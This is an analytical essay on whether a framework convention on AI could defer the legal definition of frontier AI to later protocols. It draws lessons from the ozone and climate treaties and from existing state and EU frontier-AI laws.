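# Framework conventions on AI that leave the definition of frontier AI to later protocols

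## How a framework convention works and what it would leave undefined about AI

A framework convention is a treaty that sets out aims, general duties and institutions, and leaves the detail to later treaties called protocols. Governments have used the form mainly for environmental problems such as ozone depletion and climate change, and also for tobacco. More recently, lawyers and policy institutes have proposed a global framework convention on artificial intelligence. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that works on human rights, opened its own framework convention on AI for signature in September 2024. That convention defines AI broadly and has no separate category for the most capable models.

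Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at any given time, but the term has no agreed legal definition. Governments that want an agreement on frontier AI can therefore settle which models it covers before they sign, or sign first and leave that decision to a later protocol. Older treaties offer some evidence about how signing first turns out.

The term "framework convention" has no official legal definition. Nele Matz-Lück's *Framework Conventions as Regulatory Tools* (2009) finds no fixed model, only a set of shared characteristics. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement on how treaties work, has no separate rules for framework conventions because states began using them only later, as Villalobos and Maas explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*. A framework convention is therefore an ordinary treaty, and so is each of its protocols. The secretariat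 of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC) told negotiators in *Possible Features of a Protocol or Another Legal Instrument* (1996) that titling a text "convention" or "protocol" makes no difference in treaty law.

### From adoption to protocol

Negotiations end with adoption, the formal act that settles the text. According to the United Nations Treaty Collection's *Treaty Reference Guide*, when a treaty is negotiated inside an international organisation, a representative body of that organisation usually adopts it by resolution. A specially convened conference can instead adopt a text by a vote of two thirds of the states present and voting, unless the same majority chooses another rule. The World Health Organization's tobacco convention followed the first procedure. The American Society of International Law's *World Health Organization's Framework Convention for Tobacco Control* lists six negotiating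 sessions between October 2000 and February 2003, after which the text still needed a two-thirds vote of the World Health Assembly.

States then sign the convention. If a treaty requires ratification, signing commits a state only to continue the process and, in good faith, to do nothing that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Ratification is the binding step, and the interval before it gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any legislation it needs.

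The treaty then enters into force once its conditions are met, usually a fixed number of ratifications, and only for the states that have consented. States concluded the climate convention on 9 May 1992, and it entered into force on 21 March 1994, a little over 22 months later (United Nations, 1992). Some treaties also require ratifications from a certain category of state. Drafters of an AI treaty might well want to require ratification by the countries where the leading developers work, since the treaty would achieve little without them, but this requirement would also let those countries prevent the treaty from entering into force.

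After the treaty enters into force, its member states meet regularly as the Conference of the Parties, which reviews the treaty and may add to it. Article 17 of the *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* allows the conference to adopt protocols at any ordinary session, provided the secretariat has circulated the proposed text at least six months earlier. The article does not specify what majority is needed. Where parties decide by consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if nobody objects, one state can block a protocol's adoption.

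Talks on a protocol often start from a negotiating mandate, a decision by the member states that authorises the talks and fixes what the result may contain. The Berlin Mandate, under which climate negotiators worked in 1996, provided for new commitments only for the countries listed in Annex I of the UN climate convention (UNFCCC), mostly industrialised ones. When the UNFCCC secretariat surveyed how other treaties divide duties between rich and poor countries, it told the negotiators that this material was not directly relevant to their work. Member states could similarly use a mandate for a protocol on frontier AI to limit whose models are discussed, before anyone has drafted a definition.

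States then follow the same sequence for the protocol. They adopt, sign and ratify it, and it enters into force under the conditions it sets. Under Article 17, only parties to the climate convention may join a protocol, and only the protocol's parties take decisions under it. A state can therefore ratify the convention, help to negotiate a protocol and then decline to join it. If a protocol defines frontier AI, a government that dislikes the definition can stay out of the protocol and remain a full party to the convention.

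The literature disagrees on whether a framework convention makes later protocols easier to conclude. The United Nations Treaty Collection credits protocols of this kind with "a more simplified and accelerated treaty-making process". Matz-Lück holds that protocols, being subject to the same treaty law, are "not per se easier to negotiate or more flexible than other agreements". She is plainly right about procedure, since a protocol skips none of the steps. But the convention does supply a standing forum, a secretariat and an agreed statement of purpose. These probably save time when states already want a protocol, but help much less when an important state does not.

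### What the first treaty contains

A framework convention normally has at least three kinds of clause. Some state the objectives of the convention and its future protocols, some place broad duties on the parties, and others set up institutions, usually a Conference of the Parties and a secretariat. *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, from 1985, is a typical example. In UNEP's list of its articles, Article 2 covers general obligations, Article 6 the Conference of the Parties, Article 7 the secretariat and Article 8 the adoption of protocols.

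The duties are vague but binding. Article 2 of *The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* requires parties to take "appropriate measures" against harm from human activities that modify the ozone layer. A government that did nothing would be in breach, but it would be hard to establish how much a government must do. Villalobos and Maas describe such duties as a floor without a ceiling. Governments can legislate well beyond them, but reluctant ones can do only the minimum and put off anything more.

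A framework convention differs from a self-contained treaty on one issue, which Matz-Lück calls the "piecemeal" approach. In a piecemeal treaty, states regulate one part of a larger problem as it stands when they negotiate, and they set up no process for further agreements. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is close to this type. Parties know what they are accepting when they ratify it, because its third article already obliges states to accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that check whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

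Self-contained treaties are rigid. Unless a treaty provides otherwise, amending it requires every party's consent, and states have found multilateral treaties hard to amend even under easier rules. Villalobos and Maas worry that a single specific AI treaty could lock in its rules for decades. They invoke the Collingridge dilemma, named after the writer David Collingridge, which holds that a technology is easy to control early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, but difficult to control by the time those effects are clear. The dilemma supports waiting for a protocol, because negotiators can learn more first, but it also counts against waiting, because the technology can become entrenched in the meantime.

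Another argument for the framework method is that it helps states reach agreement. *From public health to international law*, an article written while the tobacco convention was still in preparation, says that states make more progress towards the overall goal when they divide the obligations into smaller, more manageable pieces. Europe's treatment of air pollution fits this premise quite well. The 1979 Convention on Long-Range Transboundary Air Pollution asked its parties for policies and strategies, and its protocols then dealt with pollutants more or less one at a time. The 1985 sulphur protocol required parties to cut emissions or cross-border flows by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993.

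States can also combine the two approaches in a hybrid convention, which sets specific duties where they already agree and defers the rest. The Basel Convention regulates the movement of hazardous waste across borders in detail, but its negotiators left liability for damage to a later protocol. Villalobos and Maas recommend a hybrid for AI.

### What negotiators can put off

An AI treaty can leave at least three things for later: the definition of its scope, its duties and its means of checking compliance. Deferring one does not require deferring the others, but treaty proposals tend to treat "leaving the details for later" as one decision.

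The scope definition is the clause that decides which things or activities a treaty covers. Negotiators can write it into the main text, leave it to a protocol, or put it in an annex that the parties can change. The 1972 London Convention on dumping at sea took the annex route. It had a "black list" of wastes that no one may dump and a "grey list" of wastes that need a special permit, and a two-thirds majority of the parties could amend both. The treaty had a definite scope from the start, and the parties could still move it without negotiating a new treaty. (Exclusions are a separate matter. An exclusion takes an activity out of a treaty, military use for instance, even though the activity meets the scope definition.)

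A framework convention can leave duties to a later protocol, as happened with sulphur, or to a decision by a body that the treaty creates. Under the whaling convention, a commission can set seasons, closed waters and permitted gear by a three-quarters vote, and its rules bind every party that does not object in time. States can therefore add duties later without another round of ratification, provided they are willing to accept votes they might lose, or at least rules that bind them unless they opt out.

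Checking compliance is the part that framework conventions most often neglect. Villalobos and Maas observe that most have no strong implementation mechanism and leave the subject to protocols. The ozone regime's non-compliance procedure, for example, came in with the Montreal Protocol. For AI, Villalobos and Maas would prefer verification from the outset. Failing that, they suggest a basic system that the Conference of the Parties could develop, possibly without a protocol.

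For frontier AI, these choices could produce quite different treaties. One might define the covered models exactly but require only "appropriate measures" for them. Another might require every party to have covered models tested before release, but leave the list of those models to an annex. A third could specify both the models and the tests and leave inspections for later.

Of the three, however, the scope definition is the least safe to postpone, because its absence does the most to weaken the others. A precise definition with weak duties is still somewhat useful, because governments can at least count the same models and exchange information about them. Strict duties without a definition are weaker than they look, because each government decides for itself which of its companies' models they cover and can easily exempt a national champion. Inspection depends even more on the definition,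 since an inspector has to know which models to ask about.

### Drawing a line around frontier AI

Ozone negotiators could name specific chemicals, whose properties don't change, but "frontier" describes a model's position relative to other models on a certain date. A model can drop out of the category because a competitor releases a better one, even though it can still do the same harm as before. A treaty on frontier AI would need to establish whether it covers only the leading models at a given time or every model above some fixed level, a group that keeps growing.

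Loose wording can obscure the problem of defining AI, but it doesn't solve it. Villalobos and Maas use "advanced AI" for both general-purpose systems with strong, near-human performance across many tasks, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus, and narrow systems that outperform humans at specific tasks, such as the protein-structure program AlphaFold. That is precise enough for an academic chapter written in 2024, but a regulator would have to specify which humans, which tasks and which version of Claude Opus.

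Legislators have so far drawn the line in one of three ways, and often in a mixture of them:

- **By training compute**, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. California's Senate Bill 53, as enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties. The law has been in effect since January 2026.
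- **By capability.** The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models according to what they can do, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) briefing puts it. In the version adopted in 2024, the strictest tier turns on capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, with a compute figure as a presumption. The rules on models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). The act as a whole, which the EU amended in 2026, takes full effect in 2028.
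- **By developer.** New York's RAISE Act covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the state opened registration in November 2026 and that developers must register by 1 January 2027.

Passing a law has not settled its scope, even within one jurisdiction. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier-AI statutes (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026), but *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) lists which companies the rules should cover among the choices California still faces in implementing its law. In July 2026, two members of Congress proposed the FRONTIER Act, which would vary duties with the size of the developer (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). That month, the White House was reportedly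 close to finishing a voluntary scheme for reviewing frontier models before release, but what counted as a frontier model was still unclear (Hess, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, 2026).

Treaty negotiators would face all of these difficulties, and any line drawn by compute, capability or company size would also burden some countries more than others. Treaties already use some relative terms. The 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides requires national emission standards based on the "best available technologies which are economically feasible", a standard that changes as technology does, and a technical annex gives parties guidance on applying it. Governments could use "frontier" in a treaty in a similar way if they trusted whoever maintained the annex.

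It is harder to predict whether they would ever get as far as the annex. Matz-Lück sees the use of a framework convention as a sign of political stalemate. If that is right, the dispute over definitions will still be unresolved when talks on the protocol begin. Defenders of the method expect the intervening years of meetings and shared evidence to make the dispute easier to settle.

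## Ozone: the Vienna Convention of 1985 and the Montreal Protocol of 1987

The treaties on the ozone layer are the one outstanding success that defenders of the framework method can cite. Governments adopted the Vienna Convention in March 1985 without controlling any chemicals, then added controls thirty months later in the Montreal Protocol. Countries have since phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to Meg Seki, head of the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves both treaties. It is less clear how much the convention contributed to this.

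### What states defined in 1985

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents, partly because they hardly react with anything. This stability also lets them survive until they reach the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them up and releases chlorine, which destroys ozone. Scientists foresaw the threat in the 1970s, as Solomon, Alcamo and Ravishankara recount in *Unfinished business after five decades of ozone-layer science and policy* (2020).

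Article 1 of the *1985 Vienna Convention for the protection of the ozone layer* defines the ozone layer as "the layer of atmospheric ozone above the planetary boundary layer" (roughly the lowest kilometre of air). It defines adverse effects as changes in the physical environment or in living things, "including changes in climate", that do significant harm to human health, ecosystems or useful materials. It also defines "alternative substances" as those that reduce or avoid such effects. The convention does not define the chemicals that these substances would replace.

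The Vienna Convention names specific chemicals only in Annex I, which deals with research and monitoring. The annex lists substances that scientists thought could modify the ozone layer, including CFC-11, CFC-12, CFC-113 and CFC-114. It also lists methane, carbon dioxide, hydrogen and water, which nobody proposed to restrict. Parties had to study these substances and exchange data on them. The convention did not limit how much of them a country could make, sell or release, and its general duty to take "appropriate measures" included no figures or dates.

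Still, the annex shows that the negotiators knew quite well which chemicals they were arguing about. This weakens ozone as a precedent for leaving a scope definition to a protocol, because in 1985 states postponed mainly the duties.

### Why there was no protocol in 1985

The negotiators had hoped to do more. Talks began in January 1982, when the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) brought together a working group of legal and technical experts in Stockholm. In 1983 Finland, Norway and Sweden proposed an annex to limit CFCs. The United States and Canada later joined them, and the five became known as the Toronto Group, which pressed for a protocol banning CFCs in most spray cans. The European Community, the forerunner of the EU, wanted a cap on production capacity.

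Each side proposed a measure it had already adopted. The United States had banned most CFC sprays in 1978, so a worldwide ban would have cost it almost nothing. The Community had frozen its production capacity in 1980, and because its factories were running well below capacity, a cap would have let them increase output for years. Neither side accepted the other's measure, and the Vienna conference produced a convention but no protocol.

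The Vienna conference also adopted a resolution, separate from the convention, that was in effect a negotiating mandate. In it, governments asked UNEP to continue the talks and to call a diplomatic conference, if possible in 1987, to adopt a protocol on CFCs. They also urged one another to control emissions in the meantime.

### From Vienna to Montreal

In May 1985, two months after the Vienna conference, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Nobody had predicted this. Solomon and colleagues write that the threat proved "far worse than forecast".

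The ozone hole's influence on the negotiators is less clear than popular accounts suggest. Scientists had not yet proved that CFCs caused it, and the team that gathered the decisive aircraft measurements announced its results two weeks after the Montreal conference. Delegates formally relied on global models, which predicted slower and more moderate losses. But the hole kept ozone depletion in the news and made waiting for more evidence much harder to defend.

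American pressure is easier to trace. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1984 for failing to regulate CFCs further, and the settlement required the agency to decide by 1987 whether to do so. Members of Congress introduced bills to restrict imports from countries without comparable controls. In November 1986 the US government proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95 per cent. Foreign producers now risked losing American customers with or without a treaty.

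The prospect of national rules also changed what American companies wanted. If the US government was going to regulate anyway, they were better off with their European and Japanese competitors under the same limits. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which represented American makers and users of the chemicals, accepted the idea of an international limit on growth. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, took a similar position.

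Substitutes for CFCs were only partly available in 1987, although explanations of the protocol often describe them as available. HCFC-22, a substitute for some uses, was already on sale, but HFC-134a, which later replaced CFC-12 in car air conditioners, still needed years of toxicity testing. DuPont had largely shelved its research on substitutes around 1980 because customers would not pay more for them while CFCs stayed cheap. By 1987 it estimated that it could bring some to market in about five years if regulation created the demand. The industry was fairly confident that it could make substitutes, and a few firms expected to profit from them.

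Formal talks on the protocol opened in Geneva in December 1986. Within the European Community, West Germany moved towards supporting deep cuts, while Britain and France were reluctant. Governments adopted the text in Montreal on 16 September 1987.

### How the protocol defines its object

The Montreal Protocol lists the substances it controls and contains no general test of what depletes ozone. The 1987 wording of Article 1, which the Ozone Secretariat reproduces, defines a "controlled substance" as a substance listed in Annex A, "whether existing alone or in a mixture".

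The definition leaves out any substance inside a manufactured product, unless the product is just a container for transport or storage. It therefore covers CFC-12 in a cylinder but not in a finished refrigerator. Governments did not need to count the gas in the refrigerator because they had already counted it when someone made or imported it in bulk.

Annex A weights each substance by its ozone-depleting potential, the amount of ozone that a tonne of it destroys over its lifetime in the atmosphere compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The 1987 annex had two groups, one of CFCs and one of halons, which are bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers.

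| Group | Substance | Weight in 1987 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| I | CFC-11 | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-12 | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-113 | 0.8 |
| I | CFC-114 | 1.0 |
| I | CFC-115 | 0.6 |
| II | Halon-1211 | 3.0 |
| II | Halon-1301 | 10.0 |
| II | Halon-2402 | to be determined |

To find a country's level for a group, officials multiply the tonnes of each substance by its weight and add the results. Suppose that a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-12 and 50 tonnes of CFC-115 in a year:

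(100 × 1.0) + (50 × 0.6) = 100 + 30 = 130 weighted tonnes

The protocol limits the total for each group of chemicals and leaves each country to decide how to meet it. A country might, for example, get the same credit for making 30 tonnes less CFC-12 as for giving up CFC-115 altogether. Japan's electronics industry cleaned components with CFC-113 and had no good replacement, so Japan would have preferred to leave that chemical off the list. With a group total, it could accept the listing and make its early cuts in other CFCs. No country could offset halons against CFCs, however, because each group has its own limit.

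The protocol restricts both production and consumption. Consumption is an accounting figure:

consumption = production + imports − exports

If the same country imports 20 weighted tonnes and exports 40, its consumption is 130 + 20 − 40 = 110. No one has to survey the users, and unsold gas in a warehouse counts as consumed. From 1993, exports to countries outside the protocol no longer reduced a country's consumption. If all 40 tonnes went to such countries, consumption would be 150.

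Negotiators did leave some details for later, including the weight of halon-2402, which the parties afterwards set at 6.0, and the procedure for dealing with non-compliance. The 1987 definition of production also subtracts any amount that a country destroys by "technologies to be approved by the Parties". The parties are still approving these technologies, and the Ozone Secretariat reports that they added steam plasma arc at their November 2026 meeting in Kigali. These gaps were narrow, and the protocol could operate while the parties filled them.

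An AI treaty could use a list and a formula in the same way, but its formula would need a weight for how much harm a model can do. Some legislators use training compute, which does not measure that.

### The first cuts

The 1987 limits were modest compared with what followed. Industrialised countries had to hold their CFC production and consumption at 1986 levels from July 1989, then reduce them to 80 per cent of those levels from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. The protocol required only a freeze on halons, from 1992. Countries could exceed the production limits slightly to supply developing countries. The Soviet Union, part-way through a five-year plan, obtained a clause that let it count certain factories it was still building towards its 1986 baseline.

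Developing countries with low consumption could delay each step by ten years. The threshold was 0.3 kilograms a head.

### Adjustments and amendments

One of the two ways the parties can change the protocol is by adjustment, which alters the weights or limits for substances already in an annex. The parties must first try for consensus. If that fails, two thirds of those voting can decide. Under the 1987 text, this majority also had to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption. It must now instead include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. An adjustment takes effect six months after the UN notifies the parties, without ratification by any parliament, and binds all parties, including any that voted against it.

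The parties used this power almost at once. In London in 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for industrialised countries. They have also changed weights. The *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* lowered the figure for methyl bromide, a fumigant, from 0.7 to 0.6, so that 100 tonnes of it counted as 60 weighted tonnes instead of 70.

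In practice the parties have adopted adjustments by consensus. The voting rule probably still affects the outcome, since a government that holds out knows the others could outvote it.

To add a new chemical, the parties need an amendment. They can adopt one by a two-thirds majority if consensus fails, but it binds only the states that ratify it. There have been five, in 1990, 1992, 1997, 1999 and 2016. The definition of a controlled substance has grown with them and, in the Ozone Secretariat's current text, covers Annexes A, B, C, E and F. (Annex D lists products, for use in the trade rules.)

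The 2016 Kigali Amendment added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the *1987 Montreal Protocol* under a separate control article, 2J. Manufacturers had adopted HFCs to replace CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, and by 2016 their consumption was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year. Small island states first proposed controls in 2009, but India, China and several other countries objected for years that the subject belonged in the climate talks.

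The amendment on HFCs took seven years to negotiate, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). It needed 20 ratifications and entered into force at the start of 2019. By October 2026, 175 of the protocol's 198 parties had ratified it; the other 23 had duties on CFCs but none on HFCs. The amendment weights each gas by its effect on the climate and requires cuts of 80 or 85 per cent, with deadlines from 2036 to 2047 depending on the country. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

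The lawyers had to explain how a treaty on the ozone layer could cover gases that do not deplete it. They relied on the Vienna Convention, which requires parties to protect people and the environment from adverse effects, including changes in climate. This use of a broad phrase from 1985, 31 years later, is perhaps the clearest case in the ozone record of the framework helping a later agreement. The phrase probably did not change anyone's mind, though. India and China agreed to a text that gave developing countries later deadlines and money.

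### Trade and money

Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties, because limits on a handful of countries would have achieved little if factories could have moved outside the protocol. From 1990, parties could no longer import controlled substances from non-parties unless those countries had shown that they complied with the protocol. The article also provided for bans on importing products that contained the substances, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those that stayed out had fewer countries to trade these goods with.

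The rule on entry into force served the same purpose. The protocol needed only eleven ratifications, but the ratifying states had to account for at least two thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, so it could not have taken effect without the United States and the European Community.

Trade restrictions did not bring in China or India at first. Both objected that they would have to pay for a problem that richer countries had caused, and the 1987 text offered them little. In 1990 the parties replaced its Article 10, headed "Technical assistance", with provision for a Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay the extra costs of compliance in developing ones. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992. China had been a party to the Vienna Convention since 1989, so for about two years it belonged to the framework without being bound by the protocol's limits.

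At the November 2026 meeting, the parties agreed on US$695 million for the fund's work from 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier years.

### The ozone layer since 1987

The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and UNEP sponsor a scientific assessment every four years. In the 2022 assessment, scientists projected that if current policies continue, the ozone layer will return to its 1980 condition by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades. The executive summary of the next assessment has been published, and the full report will follow at the end of 2026, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's web page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

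The Antarctic ozone hole of 2026 was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex, the ring of wind around Antarctica, and still expects the ozone layer to recover later this century. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their 2000 peak.

One threat to these dates is the exclusion of feedstock, meaning raw material for other chemicals, from the treaty's definition of production. The 1987 definition subtracted only what a country destroyed, but the parties later changed it to also subtract anything used entirely as feedstock. The 2022 assessment found that factories have released more of this feedstock than expected, according to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026). The exclusion had seemed safe because a factory that turns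 a gas into something else should release very little of it. *Repair delayed* (2026), an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, reports research suggesting that feedstock emissions and space debris could set recovery back by up to a decade. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) also link a delay to industry in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*.

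The feedstock problem shows that a precise definition may not be enough to protect the ozone layer. Even if governments list every chemical correctly, the layer's recovery can be delayed by years because the definition of "production" subtracts amounts used as feedstock. The subtraction is in Article 1, so removing it would probably take an amendment, which governments would have to ratify.

### How much the framework explains

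The Vienna Convention's Conference of the Parties could not have adopted the Montreal Protocol, because it did not yet exist. The convention entered into force on 22 September 1988, according to the United Nations' text of the 1985 convention, a year after governments had adopted the protocol. UNEP called the Montreal conference under the 1985 resolution, which governments could have passed without a convention. This legal history does not fit the usual reading, although the order of events does. On that reading, the convention caused the success because states agreed on a purpose, studied the problem together and came to trust one another enough to accept limits.

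Governments had been discussing limits on CFCs since the Nordic proposal of 1983, two years before the convention. They signed the convention partly because it was what remained when those discussions failed. The Montreal Protocol therefore seems at least as much a second attempt at the failed negotiation as a product of the framework convention.

The rival explanation is that CFCs were an unusually easy case. Fewer than two dozen companies made most of the world's supply, in a small number of countries, so a few governments could settle most of the problem between them. Inspectors could identify the chemicals, which were specific molecules, and companies could count them by the tonne. Producers expected to be able to sell substitutes. These conditions explain much that the convention cannot, including why American industry changed its position in 1986, when the convention had not changed.

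These favourable conditions don't explain everything, since the same companies and molecules existed in 1985, when the talks failed. Between 1985 and 1987 the evidence became more alarming and the threat of American regulation more credible, and the resolution set a date by which governments had to respond. The convention's contribution is hard to separate from these factors. It probably helped to keep reluctant governments involved, but nobody can show that they would have left without it. The climate treaties are a better test of the framework convention because they use the same form in much less favourable conditions.

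A better argument for the framework method is that waiting produced a stronger protocol. If governments had insisted on specific duties in 1985, they would most likely have agreed to a ban on spray cans or a generous cap on factory capacity, or failed to agree at all. By waiting, they got limits on total production and consumption. The delay was useful because new evidence arrived quickly and the negotiators already had a short list of chemicals to apply it to.

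Having a standing forum did not make the ozone regime's later agreement on HFCs quick. Governments agreed on the CFC protocol less than six years after the first meeting in 1982, and for most of that time they had no convention. Agreement on HFCs took seven years, although by then the parties had a secretariat, a fund, annual meetings and a record of success. The comparison is rough, and HFCs were harder in some respects because demand for air conditioning was growing fast in hot developing countries.

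The power of adjustment did more. The parties used it to move from a commitment to halve CFCs to a commitment to abolish them in less than three years, and no state had to ratify the change before it became binding. That power comes from the Montreal Protocol, and negotiators could have written it into a single treaty.

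## Climate: the 1992 convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement

The UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) follows the Vienna Convention's form, and its preamble recalls both ozone treaties. Governments negotiated it in under two years, and it entered into force in 1994. Its first protocol, the Kyoto Protocol, took almost eleven more years to enter into force, and did so without the United States. Since the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments have relied mainly on pledges that each country sets for itself.

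### What governments settled in 1992

The UNFCCC defines greenhouse gases as natural or man-made gases in the atmosphere "that absorb and re-emit infrared radiation". This is a general test, whereas the Montreal Protocol lists the substances it controls. Read literally, the UNFCCC definition covers water vapour, which nobody wanted to regulate. The breadth did no harm, because the convention set no limit on any gas.

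The convention's main duties exclude gases that the Montreal Protocol controls, so that governments would not regulate CFCs twice. The scope of such an exclusion can change whenever the other treaty does. When governments added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol in 2016, they included an article stating that they did not intend to remove those gases from the climate treaties.

The 1992 convention lists countries by name in two annexes. Annex I originally had 35 countries and the European Economic Community. The countries were the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, together with Russia and other former communist states. Annex II had only the OECD members and the Community. All parties had to compile inventories of their emissions and draw up national programmes, but only those in Annex I accepted anything like a target, and those in Annex II also had to help pay developing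 countries' costs.

The 1992 convention's emissions target was vague. Article 4(2)(a) mentions a return "by the end of the present decade to earlier levels" of emissions but doesn't specify the level. The 1990 level appears only in Article 4(2)(b), which sets no date for reaching it. European governments had wanted a commitment to hold emissions at 1990 levels by 2000, but the US government under George H. W. Bush had refused. In 2000 American emissions were about 14 per cent above their 1990 level, but it would have been hard to show that the United States had breached the convention.

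The convention required the parties to review these commitments at their first conference and again by the end of 1998. The first review led to the Kyoto Protocol. At the second, in Buenos Aires, the parties could not agree on a conclusion, and they have put off the review ever since.

### Putting a number on "dangerous"

The convention's objective is to stabilise greenhouse gases at "a level that would prevent dangerous anthropogenic interference with the climate system", but it does not specify that level. Scientists can estimate the damage at different levels, but governments have to decide how much they will accept. A rise in sea level that the Netherlands can manage would put much of Tuvalu under water.

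In 1996, EU ministers proposed limiting warming to 2°C above pre-industrial temperatures. In Copenhagen in December 2009, a group of leaders drafted an accord that recognised "the scientific view" that warming should stay below 2°C. Bolivia, Sudan, Tuvalu, Venezuela and a few others objected, so the conference took note of the accord without adopting it. A year later in Cancún, the parties adopted the 2°C limit as a formal decision and agreed to consider 1.5°C, the limit that small island states wanted. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, they set the goal of holding warming "well below" 2°C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5°C.

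None of these texts defines "dangerous". The 1992 objective concerns the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, while the later goals concern temperature, and scientists can only estimate a range of temperatures for a given concentration. In practice, most governments treat the Paris figures as the definition.

The parties took 18 years to adopt a temperature limit. They negotiated the Kyoto Protocol in the meantime, so its targets reflected what each country would accept rather than an agreed limit. Waiting did allow a stricter limit, since few large emitters would have considered 1.5°C in the 1990s. But the world had warmed by about 1°C by 2015, which made the stricter limit much harder to meet.

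### The Kyoto Protocol

At the first Conference of the Parties, in Berlin in April 1995, governments found the 1992 commitments inadequate and adopted the Berlin Mandate, which confined new commitments to Annex I countries. It called for numerical limits on their emissions by set dates and made the third conference, in 1997, the deadline for negotiations. Governments adopted the protocol at that conference, in Kyoto, on 11 December 1997.

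The ban on new commitments for developing countries kept the United States, then the largest emitter, out of the protocol. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed signing any agreement that bound industrialised countries unless developing countries also took on specific commitments in the same period. The American delegation had accepted the ban in Berlin. A treaty needs the approval of two thirds of the senators present, so American ratification was already very unlikely more than four months before the Kyoto conference.

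The choice of gases was easier. The EU and Japan proposed limiting carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, while the United States wanted to add three groups of industrial gases. Annex A of the protocol lists all six. Governments added a seventh, nitrogen trifluoride, in 2012.

To add different gases together, officials convert each into the amount of carbon dioxide that would trap as much heat over 100 years. The parties took the conversion factors from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and have updated them since.

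| Gas | Factor in Kyoto's first period | Factor for reporting under Paris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carbon dioxide | 1 | 1 |
| Methane | 21 | 28 |
| Nitrous oxide | 310 | 265 |
| HFC-23 | 11,700 | 12,400 |
| Sulphur hexafluoride | 23,900 | 23,500 |

The old factors counted a tonne of methane as 21 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and the new ones count it as 28. A country that emits 100 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 1 million tonnes of methane therefore had a total of 121 million tonnes under the old factors and has 128 million under the new ones. The parties can change the factors by a conference decision, which no parliament has to ratify. Under Article 5 of the protocol, a change applies only to targets set afterwards, so new science could not make an existing target harder to meet. An AI treaty could treat measures of training compute or capability in the same way.

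Each industrialised country received a budget for the five years from 2008 to 2012:

budget = base-year emissions × target percentage × 5

The base year was usually 1990. The EU's target was 92 per cent of base-year emissions, the United States' was 93 per cent and Australia's was 108 per cent. A country that had emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and accepted a target of 92 per cent could emit 460 million tonnes over the five-year period, divided among the years however it chose. It could buy allowances if it emitted more than that and sell them if it emitted less.

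The Kyoto Protocol set exact targets, but negotiators left the rules for emissions trading, the treatment of forests and the consequences of missing a target to later talks. Those talks collapsed in The Hague in 2000 and succeeded in Marrakesh a year later. Deferring the rules delayed ratification, because most industrialised countries waited for the result before they ratified.

The Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 parties had ratified it, including Annex I countries that had produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia for about 17. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001, the threshold could not be met without Russia, because the other Annex I countries accounted for only about 47 per cent. Russia ratified in November 2004,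 some months after the EU had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005.

All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first period met their targets, some by buying credits. This is weaker evidence of the protocol's effect than it seems, because emissions in the former communist states had already collapsed with their economies in the early 1990s. Canada, which was far above its target, withdrew. China, which had no target, overtook the United States as the largest emitter in the mid-2000s.

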